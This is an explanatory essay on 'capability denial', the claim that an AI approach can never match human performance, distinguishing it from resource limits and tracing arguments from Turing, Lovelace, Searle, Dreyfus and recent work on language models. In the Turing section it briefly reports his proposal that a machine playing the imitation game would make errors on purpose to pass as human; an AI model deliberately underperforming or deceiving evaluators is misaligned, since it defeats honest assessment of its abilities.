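# Capability denialism in AI: claims that an approach can never match people, and how they differ from claims about limited resources

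## What it means to say that an AI approach can never match people

Capability denial is the claim that a particular way of building artificial intelligence (AI) will never produce a system that does some task as well as people do, whatever anyone adds to it. Such claims were already common in 1950, when only a handful of electronic computers existed, and people now make them about chatbots. People often use the same words to make a different claim, about a capacity limit. Someone who complains that a chatbot "can't" follow a long story may mean only that the present one has too little memory or learned from too few stories, limits that a larger or better-made system of the same sort could remove.

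The term "capability denial" has no standard definition. Mounk, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, applies "AI denialism" to three opinions: that AI is incompetent, that it merely matches patterns, and that it will have little effect on the economy. *Capabilities Denial*, a post on the forum LessWrong that GPT-4 wrote from a user's prompt, proposes its title as a new term for claims that AI systems are much less powerful than they are. The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Resistance Isn't Denialism*, rejects the label as a way of dismissing critics without hearing their arguments. Here capability denial means only the claim in the opening sentence, and using the term doesn't imply that the claim is false.

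### The two claims side by side

For an approach A and a task X, a capability denial has this form:

> No system built by approach A will reach human performance at X, whatever memory, compute, data or training it gets.

A claim about a capacity limit has this one, where R is some resource:

> Systems built by A fall short at X for want of R, and enough R would close the gap.

An approach is a family of methods for building AI, such as language models or programs made of hand-written rules. A language model is a neural network, which is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Engineers train it to predict the next piece of text. Training adjusts those numbers a little at a time until the network's output on many examples comes closer to what the engineers want. Most language models are then trained further by other methods. A system matches human performance when it does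 a task as well as people do, however it works internally.

Approaches seldom have precise boundaries. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*, a research group's list of published arguments, defines "current methods" as techniques already known, with no "qualitatively new ideas", and acknowledges that this definition is imprecise. The claim that language models can never match people is easier to defend if "language model" means a network allowed to write only its final answer, but the claim then has little bearing on products that write out intermediate steps and run programs along the way. A denier who changes the definition after each success to exclude the successful system is no longer making a testable claim.

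The two templates also need different evidence. A denial covers every system that anyone could build by approach A, with any amount of resources. A single success therefore refutes it, but establishing it takes an argument about the approach itself, such as a theorem, because no number of failures is enough. A capacity claim asserts only that some amount of R would be enough. It becomes testable when its author names the amount, since otherwise a defender can respond to every new failure by asking for more. The two claims cannot both be true of the same approach and task, but refuting one capacity claim does not prove the denial, because the approach may instead need more of some other resource.

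People rarely state a denial so formally. A reader who commented on Mounk's essay came close, writing that language models lack any lasting representation of the outside world and that this flaw is fatal: "it can't be fixed, it's inherent to their approach". The claim that the flaw can't be fixed makes the comment a denial. Without that claim, an engineer could have read the comment as describing a problem to work on.

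### Four things a system can run short of

A waiter who takes twelve orders without a notepad will mix some up for lack of memory, and a notepad fixes the problem. An AI system's memory includes both the numbers it stores permanently and the material it can keep available while it works.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a system. Having less compute is like having less time to think. A chess player with ten seconds a move plays worse than the same player with ten minutes. Data are the examples from which a system learns. A visitor who has spent two weeks in Paris has heard too little French to hold a conversation, and usually needs more exposure to the language.

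The fourth resource is the algorithm, the procedure that the system or its training follows. Someone who looks up a word by reading the dictionary from page one will find it eventually, but someone who uses alphabetical order will find it in the same book in seconds. Algorithms fit the word "resource" less well than the other three do, because they don't come in quantities that can be increased. A sufficiently different algorithm also amounts to a new approach, which is another reason to ask what a denier means by A.

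In his 1951 BBC talk *Can Digital Computers Think?*, the mathematician Alan Turing distinguished two of these shortages. He suggested that programming a computer to behave like a brain was something like trying to write a treatise about family life on Mars while on a desert island. The writer has too little paper and would not know what to write even with enough of it. Turing regarded the lack of paper as a technical or financial problem and the lack of knowledge as more fundamental. Both are still capacity limits in the sense used here, because neither gives any reason to think the treatise could never be written.

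The same failure can be described as a sign that an approach can never match people or as a result of limited resources. For example, a language model might read a long novel and then name the wrong man as the heroine's father, a mistake an attentive reader would not make.

| | The same failure, described |
|---|---|
| As capability denial | No language model will ever follow the plot of a long novel as well as an attentive reader, however much memory, compute, data or training it gets. |
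| As a capacity limit | The model got the father wrong because the early chapters no longer fitted into the text it could keep in view. With room for the whole book, models of this kind would follow the plot as well as a reader does. |

The wrong answer alone is consistent with both descriptions. Telling them apart requires giving a model room for the whole book and asking again. If models then do as well as readers on plots of this length, the denial is false. If they still get fathers wrong, lack of room was not the only problem. But the remaining errors could come from too few novels in the training data, too little computation per question, or a poor method of searching back through the text, so they would be only weak evidence for the denial.

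Some shortages may be real and impossible to fix. The AI Impacts list includes an argument called "data hunger", taken from the psychologist Gary Marcus, that training a system to human level by current methods will require more data than anyone will be able to generate or acquire. Under the templates, this is a capacity limit because enough data would close the gap, though in practice the gap could remain forever. But the amount of data needed depends on how much a system learns from each example, which a better algorithm can change. More of one resource can make up for less of another, so a forecast that one will run out depends on assumptions about the rest.

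### Turing's "various disabilities"

Long before language models, Turing had encountered claims that machines could never match people. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too meaningless to discuss, with the imitation game, later known as the Turing test. In this game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is which. Turing then framed his question in terms of resources, asking whether a particular digital computer could play the game satisfactorily if engineers gave it adequate storage, enough speed and an appropriate programme.

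Turing went on to answer nine objections. In the fifth, "Arguments from Various Disabilities", the objector grants that machines can do everything mentioned so far but adds, "you will never be able to make one to do X". *The Turing Test*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, counts sixteen values of X in Turing's selection. They include kindness, friendliness, initiative, humour, knowing right from wrong, falling in love, and enjoying strawberries and cream. Others are more intellectual, such as using words properly, learning from experience, and doing something really new.

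Turing remarked that people who say machines can never match humans usually offer no support for the claim, and he guessed that they were generalizing from the machines they had seen. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime. They are ugly, and each does one narrow job and is useless for even a slightly different one. The person concludes that all machines must be like that. Turing called this scientific induction and thought the sample was far too small. He noted that English children may decide by the same reasoning that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

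The failures of past machines are a poor guide to what future machines can do when all the past machines shared a feature that explains the failures and that engineers can change. Turing identified small storage capacity as such a feature. The machines people knew stored very little, and until shortly before he wrote, a capacity of even a thousand digits had been very rare. He wrote that complaining that a machine lacks diversity of behaviour "is just a way of saying that it cannot have much ...".

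His definition of storage makes this reply somewhat more precise. A machine that can be in N distinct states has a storage capacity of log₂ N. A wheel with three positions has three states, so its capacity is about 1.6. The computer at Manchester had a capacity of about 165,000, which means 2 to the power of 165,000 possible states. Such a machine's next step depends only on its present state and its input. The wheel can therefore respond to a given input in at most three ways, however it is designed. In general, a machine's storage capacity limits how varied its responses can be.

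However, a computer with an enormous store can still run a very dull program, so "just a way of saying" goes a little too far. Turing's reply refutes the claim that machines can never show diversity of behaviour, which is one item on the list. It does not show that a bigger store would bring humour or kindness, and Turing did not suppose that it would.

Turing said he would be surprised if satisfactory play in the imitation game needed more than 10⁹ binary digits of storage, or about 125 megabytes. For comparison, he put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10⁹ and quoted estimates for the brain of between 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁵. He thought machines were probably fast enough already, since the parts that correspond to nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do. The remaining task was to write the programme, which sixty people working at his own rate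 of a thousand digits a day might finish in fifty years if none of their work was discarded (60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 is a little over 10⁹). As a quicker method, he proposed writing a simple programme to simulate a child's mind and then educating it, which added data to the requirements of storage, speed and a programme.

He also believed that in about fifty years a computer with 10⁹ binary digits of storage would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. Ordinary computers had passed that amount of storage well before 2000, but no program of that year played to this standard. This counts against his date and against the view that only storage was missing, but it fits his opinion that the problem was mainly one of programming.

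Turing answered several items on the list without appealing to resources. Some people said that machines "cannot make mistakes", meaning that flawless arithmetic would give a machine away in the imitation game. Turing replied that a machine programmed to play would make errors on purpose. He also distinguished errors of functioning, which are mechanical or electrical faults, from errors of conclusion, such as typing a false sentence, and saw no reason why a machine could not make the second kind. He thought it would be idiotic to build a machine that enjoyed strawberries and cream, though he allowed that the lack of such pleasures might make friendship between people and machines harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why an intelligent creature from elsewhere in the universe should have to share human tastes. Even if a machine could never enjoy strawberries, that might reveal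 little about how capable machines can become.

### Lovelace's objection

Another of the nine objections goes back to Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the 1840s about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned but never completed. Turing quotes her as saying that the engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that this is not a claim about every possible machine. Lovelace was describing one design, and her evidence gave her no reason to credit it with originality. Turing also discussed a stronger variant, that a machine can never do anything really new, and only this variant is a capability denial.

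His answer rests on a mathematical property of digital computers called universality. Given enough storage and speed and the right programme, any digital computer can mimic any discrete-state machine, meaning any machine that jumps from one definite state to another. The Analytical Engine was a universal digital computer in design. So if some discrete-state machine can originate things, the Analytical Engine could have too, with enough storage and speed and the right programme.

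The argument shows only that the choice of digital computer makes no difference in principle, so a person who denies that one digital computer could do X, whatever its resources, has to deny it of them all. It does not show that any machine can originate anything. Concluding that digital computers could match human abilities requires a further premise, that the brain is itself a machine whose behaviour a calculation could in principle predict. In *Can Digital Computers Think?* Turing conceded that people could reasonably challenge this premise, and mentioned that the physicist Arthur Eddington had done so on the grounds of quantum indeterminacy.

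Turing's argument from universality makes it hard to defend the claim that digital computers can never match people, but it does not cover narrower approaches. A single-layer perceptron, an early and very simple kind of neural network, is not a universal computer, and adding memory does not make it one. Someone who claims that a particular kind of network can never match people may have a theorem to support the claim.

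Turing had a second reply, to the complaint that machines never take us by surprise. He wrote that they often surprised him, because he did his calculations hastily and because nobody sees all the consequences of a fact at once. In the 1951 talk he added that one can give a machine orders without knowing what will come of them, much as one can plant a seed without understanding germination. In a 2001 criticism reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues called this reply "mysterious" at best, objecting that a program that surprises a careless programmer has not thereby originated anything. The encyclopedia's answer is that people originate something in nearly every conversation, by producing new sentences that suit the occasion, and that nothing in the criticism shows a computer could not do the same. Language models now produce such sentences in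 vast numbers, so anyone who still denies that computers can originate anything must mean something more demanding by the word, and has to specify what.

### Four opinions that are not capability denial

Capability denial is most often confused with opinions about what goes on inside the machine, such as whether it understands language. The American philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of English instructions for manipulating them. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and Searle follows the instructions to pass out correct answers without understanding a word of the language. Since a computer running a program only manipulates symbols as he does, he concluded, no computer understands Chinese merely by running a program. The narrow conclusion, as summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Chinese Room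 Argument*, is that programming may make a computer appear to understand language but cannot produce real understanding.

The Chinese Room argument puts no limit on performance. In *The Chinese Room*, Searle stipulates that his answers are "absolutely indistinguishable" from those of native speakers. A person could accept every step of the argument and still expect machines to outperform people at every task involving Chinese. Other surveys of the field also separate arguments about performance from arguments about inner features. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* lists arguments from "behavioral disabilities" separately from arguments from "subjective disabilities", and AI Impacts deliberately left out arguments that AI might lack inner features even while performing at human level.

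In conversation it is harder to tell whether a claim is about capability. "It will never understand a joke" could be about explaining jokes or about finding them funny. Turing listed things that machines supposedly could never do, and suspected that many of these objections were really arguments about consciousness. Describing a method a machine could use seldom impressed the objectors, who thought any mechanical method rather base. One test is whether the speaker would give up the claim if a machine did the task as well as people do. If not, the claim is not about capability. The same test applies to the phrase "stochastic parrot", which describes a language model as stringing words together by probability without understanding them. This is a description of a mechanism, and it becomes a denial of capability only when someone adds that no such mechanism could ever do the task.

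A second opinion is that success is a long way off. AI Impacts quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who compared human-level AI with the detection of gravitational waves, which came ninety-nine years after Einstein predicted them, and with controlled fusion, which people have predicted to be forty years away for more than sixty years. Brooks thought AI was a harder problem and expected it to take "hundreds of years". This forecast is very pessimistic, and an event could refute it next year, but it differs from a claim of "never" because it gives a rough date for success.

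Some people also deny that present systems can do things they demonstrably do. Mounk calls this the purest form of denialism and observes that anyone who has used a current chatbot can see the mistake. Because the claim is about present systems, people can check it by looking at what those systems do, without arguing about the limits of an approach. A well-informed denier can accept what current systems do and still claim that their approach can never match people, just as Turing's objector began by granting everything that machines had already done.

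Finally, some people expect AI to matter little to the economy. This expectation can be right even where machines match people, because whether people use a machine depends on more than its performance. Mounk, who thinks the expectation is mistaken in the long run, gives an example from medicine. Studies suggest that AI systems now equal the most skilled doctors at interpreting complicated test results, yet medical practice has changed little. Mounk attributes this to strict regulation and to a profession with every incentive to avoid being replaced.

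## Why the denied abilities are hard to define and test

Claims that machines will never match people usually concern an informal ability, such as understanding, common sense, creativity or moral judgement. Calling an ability informal can mean that people have no agreed definition of it, which makes the claim hard to check because nobody can say what would count as having the ability. It can also mean that people exercise the ability without following rules they could write down. People offer this as a reason to believe the claim, since it suggests that no programmer could write the rules either. But an ability can lack written rules and still be easy to test. Nobody can state the rules for recognizing a friend's face, for example, but a test only has to check whether a person picks out the friend.

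### Abilities that resist explicit rules

Turing agreed, under the heading "The Argument from Informality of Behaviour", that nobody could write rules telling a person what to do in every eventuality. For example, a driver learns to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but a fault might light both at once. Stopping is perhaps safest, but it may cause some new difficulty later.

As Turing reconstructed the objection, anyone who lived entirely by a fixed set of rules would be a mere machine, and nobody lives like that, so people cannot be machines. The conclusion does not follow, because the first premise does not rule out other kinds of machine. Similarly, every dog is a mammal, but so is a cat, which is not a dog.

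Turing suspected that the argument seemed plausible because people confused rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. A rule of conduct is a precept that a person can be aware of and act on, such as "Stop if you see red lights". A law of behaviour is a law of nature applied to a human body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". Turing accepted that something is a machine of some sort if and only if complete laws of behaviour govern it, so proving that no such laws govern people would prove that people are not machines. But the lack of complete rules of conduct is no evidence that the laws are missing, and scientists can never say that they have searched long enough to be sure there are none. Turing had put a small programme on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the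 next one. The programme followed rules, but an observer would probably never have found them.

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), partly accepted this reply but objected that "laws of behavior" is ambiguous. It can mean the laws of physics, which the nervous system presumably obeys, so a computer could in principle simulate a person by solving equations for the chemistry of the brain. It can also mean rules for processing information, which lead from what a person perceives to what the person does. AI researchers of the time were trying to write rules of this second kind, in programs that matched and classified symbols. Dreyfus pointed out that planes and boats also obey physics, but nobody concludes that they work by following a program.

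Dreyfus added that simulating a brain might be physically impossible, citing H. J. Bremermann's calculation that no system can process more than 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second per gram of its mass. That limit is so high that it matters only if the simulation needs an astronomical amount of calculation, and Dreyfus wrote only that it might. His case is much stronger against hand-written rules than against digital computers in general.

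Much of that case concerns language. In a conversation about promising authors, someone might say "The idea is in the pen". A program with rules about which objects fit into playpens and fountain pens can only reject the sentence or guess at its meaning. A human listener finds it odd but still understands it. A programmer could add a rule for this use, but speakers could break that rule too and still be understood.

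Dreyfus also used an argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Applying a rule requires recognizing that it covers the present situation. If that recognition takes a further rule, applying the further rule takes another, and so on without end. People escape the regress because at some point the situation makes it obvious what to do. Dreyfus held that a computer is not in a situation, so its regress can end only in data that need no interpretation, such as the holes in a punched card. He doubted that the human world breaks down into such data. Recognizing a chair, for example, involves knowing about the shape of human bodies, the custom of having furniture and the fact that people get tired. He acknowledged that a full refutation of rule-based AI would have to show that the world cannot be analysed in this way.

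### Why systems that learn need a further argument

Dreyfus's argument applies when programmers write down the rules for the ability itself. A neural network also follows rules, but they are for multiplying and adding numbers, not for recognizing chairs or pens. Turing, who hoped to educate a machine like a child, had already distinguished a learning machine's fixed rules of operation from the temporary rules that change as it learns. He expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

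Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart agreed that neural networks were a different case from rule-based AI. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), they proposed that common sense is know-how, meaning knowing what to do in a vast number of special cases. A child who plays with liquids and solids every day for several years may learn how typical ones behave without learning any theory of physics. They thought rule-based AI was failing because it assumed a theory for every domain, and that neural networks made no such assumption. Hubert Dreyfus later wrote that simulated neural networks share important structural features with the way skilled people respond to situations.

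The brothers therefore needed another premise to argue against networks, and they looked for one in generalization, which means applying what a system has learned to new cases. The sequence 2, 4, 8 can continue with 16, if each number doubles, or with 14, if the gaps grow by two. Most people share a sense of which continuations are reasonable. A network that gives an unexpected answer may still have generalized, but by a different principle. Its designer can rule out unwanted principles in advance, but the network will then work only in contexts the designer foresaw. The brothers suggested that to share our sense of what is reasonable, a network might need the brain's size and architecture, along with human needs, emotions and a body that can be hurt.

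The extra premise is that generalizing as people do requires something like a human life. Dreyfus and Dreyfus stated much of this tentatively, and concluded that networks had "a very long way to go", which is a forecast rather than a denial. The premise can also be tested. Text written by people contains much evidence about what they find similar, relevant or appropriate, and a network without a body might learn enough from it to generalize as people do.

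*Summarizing 20th century discussions*, by digikar99, includes a version of this argument about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. In a game, the rules determine what earns a reward. For everyday conduct, a designer would need a rule specifying how satisfying every possible action would be in every situation. People have no such rule because their needs and emotions guide them directly. Developers of language models have found a way to avoid writing this rule. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe how human raters label a model's outputs by how well they match the behaviour the developers want, and the developers then train the model on those labels. The raters use their own sense of what is appropriate and don't have to put it into words. The method still depends on generalization, because the model will encounter situations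 that no rater has judged.

### Turning a word into a test

When an ability has no agreed definition, people can agree on everything a machine does and still disagree about whether it has the ability. For "understanding", Keller and Eisenmann report a framework by Huili Chen and colleagues (2026) that separates ability-based accounts from model-based ones. On an ability-based account, a machine understands if it behaves satisfactorily and does well on tests. On a model-based account, it also needs suitable internal representations of the world, so a machine can meet the first standard but not the second. Denying that a machine understands is a capability denial only if the claim is about what the machine can do.

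"Human-level" is nearly as hard to define. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism in the Language of the Theory of Computation*, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2026) suggests that a system could count as human-level if people cannot distinguish its language from human language in any context, even when experts question it to check its knowledge and reasoning. He adds that not every sceptic would accept this standard. Leaving the term undefined is a problem even in mathematics, because a claimed proof that human-like AI is unattainable depends on what "human-like" means.

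To operationalise an ability is to replace the word with a test that has stated tasks and a pass mark. The list of published arguments by AI Impacts names six abilities that researchers have called difficult or impossible to engineer with current methods:

- building causal models of the world
- compositionality, which is combining known parts in systematic ways
- learning abstract rules
- dealing with hierarchical structure, such as that of sentences
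- transfer, which is applying the lessons of one task to another
- common sense

AI Impacts notes that a reader could dispute either that human-level intelligence requires a given ability or that current methods cannot produce it.

Compositionality is fairly easy to test. An examiner could invent a verb, "to blick", teach a system that it means clapping and then turning round, and ask what someone does when they blick twice and then jump. Because the verb is invented, the system can't have met the combination in training. The pass mark could be the score of adults who had the same lesson. A system that matched them on several hundred such sentences, including long ones, would have the ability as far as this test can measure it. A critic could still reply that real language combines meanings less tidily, but they would be asking for a wider test of the same kind.

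Common sense is much harder to define and test. The catalogue's description, "Using common sense to understand language and reason about new situations", uses the term it is meant to explain. Everyday situations have no obvious boundary, so an examiner who collects questions that nearly all adults answer alike without special training, such as whether a wet towel will dry overnight in a closed plastic bag, also decides which situations count. It would be fairer to ask a random sample of people to record small practical problems from their week, then compare the system with other adults on those problems. Passing would show human-level performance on problems like these. It would be weaker evidence of common sense in a kitchen, where the system would have to see and move, and a critic may have meant that kind of common sense from the start.

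### Two readings of a claim about moral thinking

In a 2023 *New York Times* essay, Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote that true intelligence is capable of moral thinking, which they described as constraining the mind's creativity with ethical principles. In a passage that Guerzhoy quotes, they called ChatGPT and similar systems "constitutionally unable to balance creativity with constraint". They said these systems either overgenerate, endorsing both ethical and unethical decisions, or undergenerate, committing to nothing. The word "constitutionally" extends the claim beyond any one version of ChatGPT.

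Guerzhoy finds two readings of the essay. The first is that no language model could produce output that looks like the result of moral thinking. The second is that crediting language models with moral thinking is a category error, because it isn't the kind of thing they can do. Guerzhoy considers the second reading more charitable, since it does not commit Chomsky and his co-authors to unproved mathematical claims.

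The claim about output can be tested against the essay's own predictions. An examiner could write a hundred new cases in which someone breaks a promise to a friend, and then vary the details. For example, adding that the friend had released the person from the promise should change the verdict, but changing the friend's name should not. A model that overgenerates would approve and condemn the same act as the wording changed, while one that undergenerates would avoid giving a verdict. People are not perfectly consistent either, so the pass mark should be based on how people answer the same cases. If a single language model matched them in its verdicts and reasons, the denial would be false for these cases. A model's refusal to take sides would be weaker evidence for the denial than it seems, because its developers may have trained it to stay out of moral disputes.

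The category-error reading is harder to test. Guerzhoy's version includes the premise that only moral thinking can produce output that looks like moral thinking, so it predicts that language models will fail, and good answers would count against it. Dropping the premise leaves only the claim that the answers would not be real moral thinking, which no answer could refute.

Evidence from inside the model would test more directly whether it merely repeats phrases about promises. Keller and Eisenmann describe work by Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues, who traced how one language model named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model first identified the state as Texas and then used that to reach Austin. Researchers could similarly look for an internal representation of a broken promise and check whether altering it changes the model's verdict. A positive result would count against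 mere repetition. It would not persuade someone who thinks that moral thinking requires consciousness or a soul, but that person's claim is no longer about what the system can do.

Others argue that because a language model was trained only to predict text, it cannot be doing anything as rich as thinking. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues conclude in *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) that such arguments do not decisively rule out mental states in language models. Keller and Eisenmann object that a simple goal can lead to complicated ways of achieving it. For example, evolution favours survival and reproduction, and animals have come to defend territories and form social bonds as a result.

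### What a failed prompt shows

Even with a good test, a wrong answer may not reveal an inability. Philosophers have long analysed abilities as conditionals. A woman sitting on a beach can swim if it is true that she would swim if she tried, even though she isn't swimming now. A version of this analysis for language models runs as follows:

A model can do X if and only if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds across many questions that call for X whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at X.

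The conditions include the wording of the prompt, any worked examples in it, and the method of choosing each next token (a word or part of a word) from the probabilities that the model calculates. An output counts as an attempt at X if it changes when the question changes in ways that matter to X, and stays the same when the question changes in other ways. Calling an output an "attempt" does not imply that the model wants anything.

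Suppose, for example, that someone asks a model for 23 + 34 and it answers 57. If it is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, but rewording the question as "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. If the prompt also tells the model to output 57 whatever the question is, the model still answers correctly, but replacing 23 with 24 makes no difference, so the answer is no evidence that it can add. The condition also rules out prompts that contain the answer, because otherwise any model could pass any test by copying.

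On this account, a failed prompt shows only that the model did not succeed under one set of conditions. It might succeed if the prompt were worded differently or included an instruction to work step by step. A refusal is not an attempt, so a model trained to refuse certain requests may still be able to carry them out. The account also applies to one model at a time, with its weights (the numbers set by training) fixed. If a thorough search found no conditions under which the model succeeded, that would be good evidence about that model but weak evidence about an entire approach.

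Language models have often miscounted the letter r in "strawberry". Grzankowski and colleagues compare this error to a problem of perception, because the model may receive the word as the three tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters. They accept that failures on slightly altered tasks can be evidence that a model lacks an ability, but only if no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with the model having it. They point out that people make predictable errors too. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, even though the Ark was Noah's, and nobody concludes from this that they cannot understand questions.

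A defender can explain away any failure by saying that an untried prompt might have succeeded. A defender who blames the prompt should therefore say which prompt would work and then try it.

### Abilities that come in degrees

Keller and Eisenmann observe that cognitive abilities lie on a continuum and vary among people, so a model's failure on a task that people can do does not show that the model lacks the ability altogether. They call it a misconception that a system either has an ability or lacks it, though both enthusiasts and critics often write as if this were true.

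The main example is theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what others believe. In one classic test, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the question is what the character thinks is inside. Tomer Ullman (2023) altered such tests, for instance by making the bag transparent so that the character could see the popcorn. The language model GPT-3.5 passed many of the original tests but failed many of the altered ones, and Ullman concluded that models like it probably had no theory of mind. Pi and colleagues (2025) examined errors on Ullman's tests and found that many came from not recognizing that a person can see into a transparent bag. Stating this in the prompt removed many of the errors.

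This supports a graded description, in which the models could keep track of beliefs but were poor at inferring what someone can see. A sceptic can fairly reply that the test was partly meant to measure this inference, and that the extra sentence supplied some of it for the model. Treating abilities as matters of degree also does not refute the claim that models can never match people, because a model could have a good deal of theory of mind and still never reach the human level. Likewise, enthusiasts should not treat one passed test as proof of the whole ability.

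### When critics change the test

Defenders of AI often complain that critics redefine an ability as soon as a machine passes the test for it. Turing described something similar when he compared the mind to an onion. When we can explain one of the mind's operations mechanically, we decide that it isn't the real mind and strip it off like a skin, only to find another skin beneath. He asked whether we would ever come to the real mind, or only to a last skin with nothing in it. He did not claim that this argument was convincing, but it describes a real habit. A critic who removes each ability from "real intelligence" once a machine has it can never be proved wrong. Guerzhoy similarly argues that too much nuance can leave a theory too flexible to refute.

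Critics can fairly complain that a test leaves out what they meant. Keller and Eisenmann recount that language models soon came close to full marks on SQuAD and GLUE, two standard tests of question answering and language understanding. Researchers responded with harder versions, and newer models soon mastered those too. People who doubted that machines understood language were never obliged to accept GLUE as the measure of it, so the move to harder tests doesn't show that they changed their standard, even though it can look that way.

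Sometimes an objection to a test leads to a better one. When GPT-4 reached human level on published false-belief tests, critics objected that the questions had probably been in its training data. This was a good reason to change the test, because having a theory of mind doesn't mean remembering the answers. For a 2024 study, Michal Kosinski had an assistant who did not know the study's hypothesis write forty new false-belief tasks, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. Both sides could learn from the result, since GPT-4 did much better than someone without theory of mind would, but worse than adults.

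A revised test is reasonable if the critic can point to something in the original claim that the old test left out, and if ordinary people can pass the new one. A test that most people would fail no longer measures human-level performance. Critics would avoid most disputes over revised tests by saying beforehand which result would change their minds.

### Whether an improved system is still the same approach

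Denials are as vague about the approach as about the ability. Many current language models write out intermediate steps before answering, run other programs, and have had further training by reinforcement learning. Someone who said in 2020 that language models would never do X may not have had such systems in mind. Each addition changes the approach in a different way, so a system that uses one can refute some denials but not others.

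| Addition | What it changes | Denial that a success refutes | Denial that it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written-out steps | The model does more computation before it answers, with the same weights | No language model can do X | No language model can do X without writing anything down first |
| A calculator or other program | Another program does part of the work | No system built around a language model can do X | No language model can do X unaided |
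| Reinforcement learning | The weights change, and reward guides the change | No network that starts out by predicting text can do X | No network trained only to predict text can do X |

People do long division on paper, so a comparison that allows them paper and forbids the model any written steps is not quite fair.

One way to separate a model from its test conditions is to count whatever stays fixed in every test as part of the model, and everything a tester may vary as a condition. The weights are then part of the model, and the prompt is a condition. When the programs around the model are elaborate enough, it makes more sense to call the whole combination a new system. This convention identifies the system that someone tested, but it does not show which systems a critic meant to say lack the ability.

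A better algorithm causes the same difficulty. Keller and Eisenmann describe how recurrent neural networks, the leading type for language around 2015, read a text word by word and compressed everything so far into a summary of fixed size. By the end of a novel, such a network would have overwritten or squeezed together much of the early chapters. The transformer, a design that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues published in 2017, processes the whole input together instead of relying on a fixed summary. Someone who had claimed that neural networks trained on text could never connect the end of a long document with its beginning would have to accept that the transformer removed a limit. If the claim had been only about recurrent networks, they could say that engineers had abandoned the approach and that the claim still stood.

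Sometimes both sides can claim the same success. Gary Marcus has long argued that human-level use of language requires symbolic reasoning and, in Guerzhoy's summary, that language models cannot do such reasoning, at least at feasible sizes. If a language model solves a hard logic puzzle by writing a short program and running it, Marcus's opponents can credit the language model, while Marcus can credit the symbolic program, as part of the kind of hybrid system he had recommended. Both descriptions are accurate, and the success refutes his claim only if the claim covered language models that can run programs.

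## Mathematical arguments that human-level AI is out of reach

No number of failed tests can prove that an approach can never match people, but a theorem could. Guerzhoy worked out what such a theorem would have to prove by sorting sceptical arguments about language models according to the mathematical claim each needs. The five claims are that human-level language is uncomputable, that it is intractable, that it is unlearnable, that language models cannot represent it, and that producing it is not a computation at all.

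### Five claims a sceptic could be making

A task is uncomputable if no algorithm can do it, even with unlimited time. Turing and the logician Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that such tasks exist. One is the halting problem, since no program can correctly work out, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. The usual argument that human thought is also beyond computers starts from a theorem by Kurt Gödel.

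A task is intractable if an algorithm for it exists but takes too long to be useful. A program that has to try every combination of answers to n yes-or-no questions needs 1,024 attempts for ten questions and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 2000 that thinking as people do requires solving the frame problem, which is to work out what an event leaves unchanged. When someone carries a cup into another room, the coffee moves too but the walls stay the same colour, and a person knows this without checking every belief they hold. The frame problem is intractable in its general form. Fodor did not claim that people always solve it exactly, so Guerzhoy takes him to be conjecturing only that human-level language may be intractable, since a claim that it is intractable would need a proof.

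Guerzhoy calls a task unlearnable if a fast enough program for it exists but no feasible amount of data would lead the training procedure to that program. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in 2022 that human-level language requires a world model, an internal model of how things behave, and that language models lack one. A large enough neural network can in principle represent a very wide range of functions, presumably including a world model. Guerzhoy therefore treats LeCun's argument as a claim that networks cannot learn a world model from text alone.

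A claim about representation is that no setting of a network's weights would let it do the task. An n-gram model, for example, chooses each word based on how often it followed the previous n − 1 words in the training text. If n is five, the model uses only the previous four words. It cannot add two ten-digit numbers written out digit by digit, because most of the digits fall outside those four words. Guerzhoy interprets the phrase "stochastic parrot" as comparing language models to n-gram models. The comparison fits a network better early in training than later, when it has learned more complicated functions.

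Finally, a sceptic may argue that speaking a language isn't a computational process, so expecting it of a computer is a category error. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller wrote in 2020 that training only on the form of language "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". They left open whether a system could learn meaning if it also learned from images, or from computer code along with its results.

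These claims differ in what they imply about adding resources:

| Claim about human-level language | Would more resources help? | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Uncomputable | No | Capability denial covering every digital computer |
| Intractable | In principle, but nobody could ever supply enough computing time | Looks like a capacity limit, but a proof would establish a denial in practice |
| Unlearnable | In principle, but nobody could ever supply enough data | Looks like a capacity limit, but a proof would establish a denial in practice |
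| Not representable | Only if a larger network of the same design could do the task | Denial if the limit holds at every size, otherwise a capacity limit |
| Category error | No | Denial only if it predicts that systems will fail |

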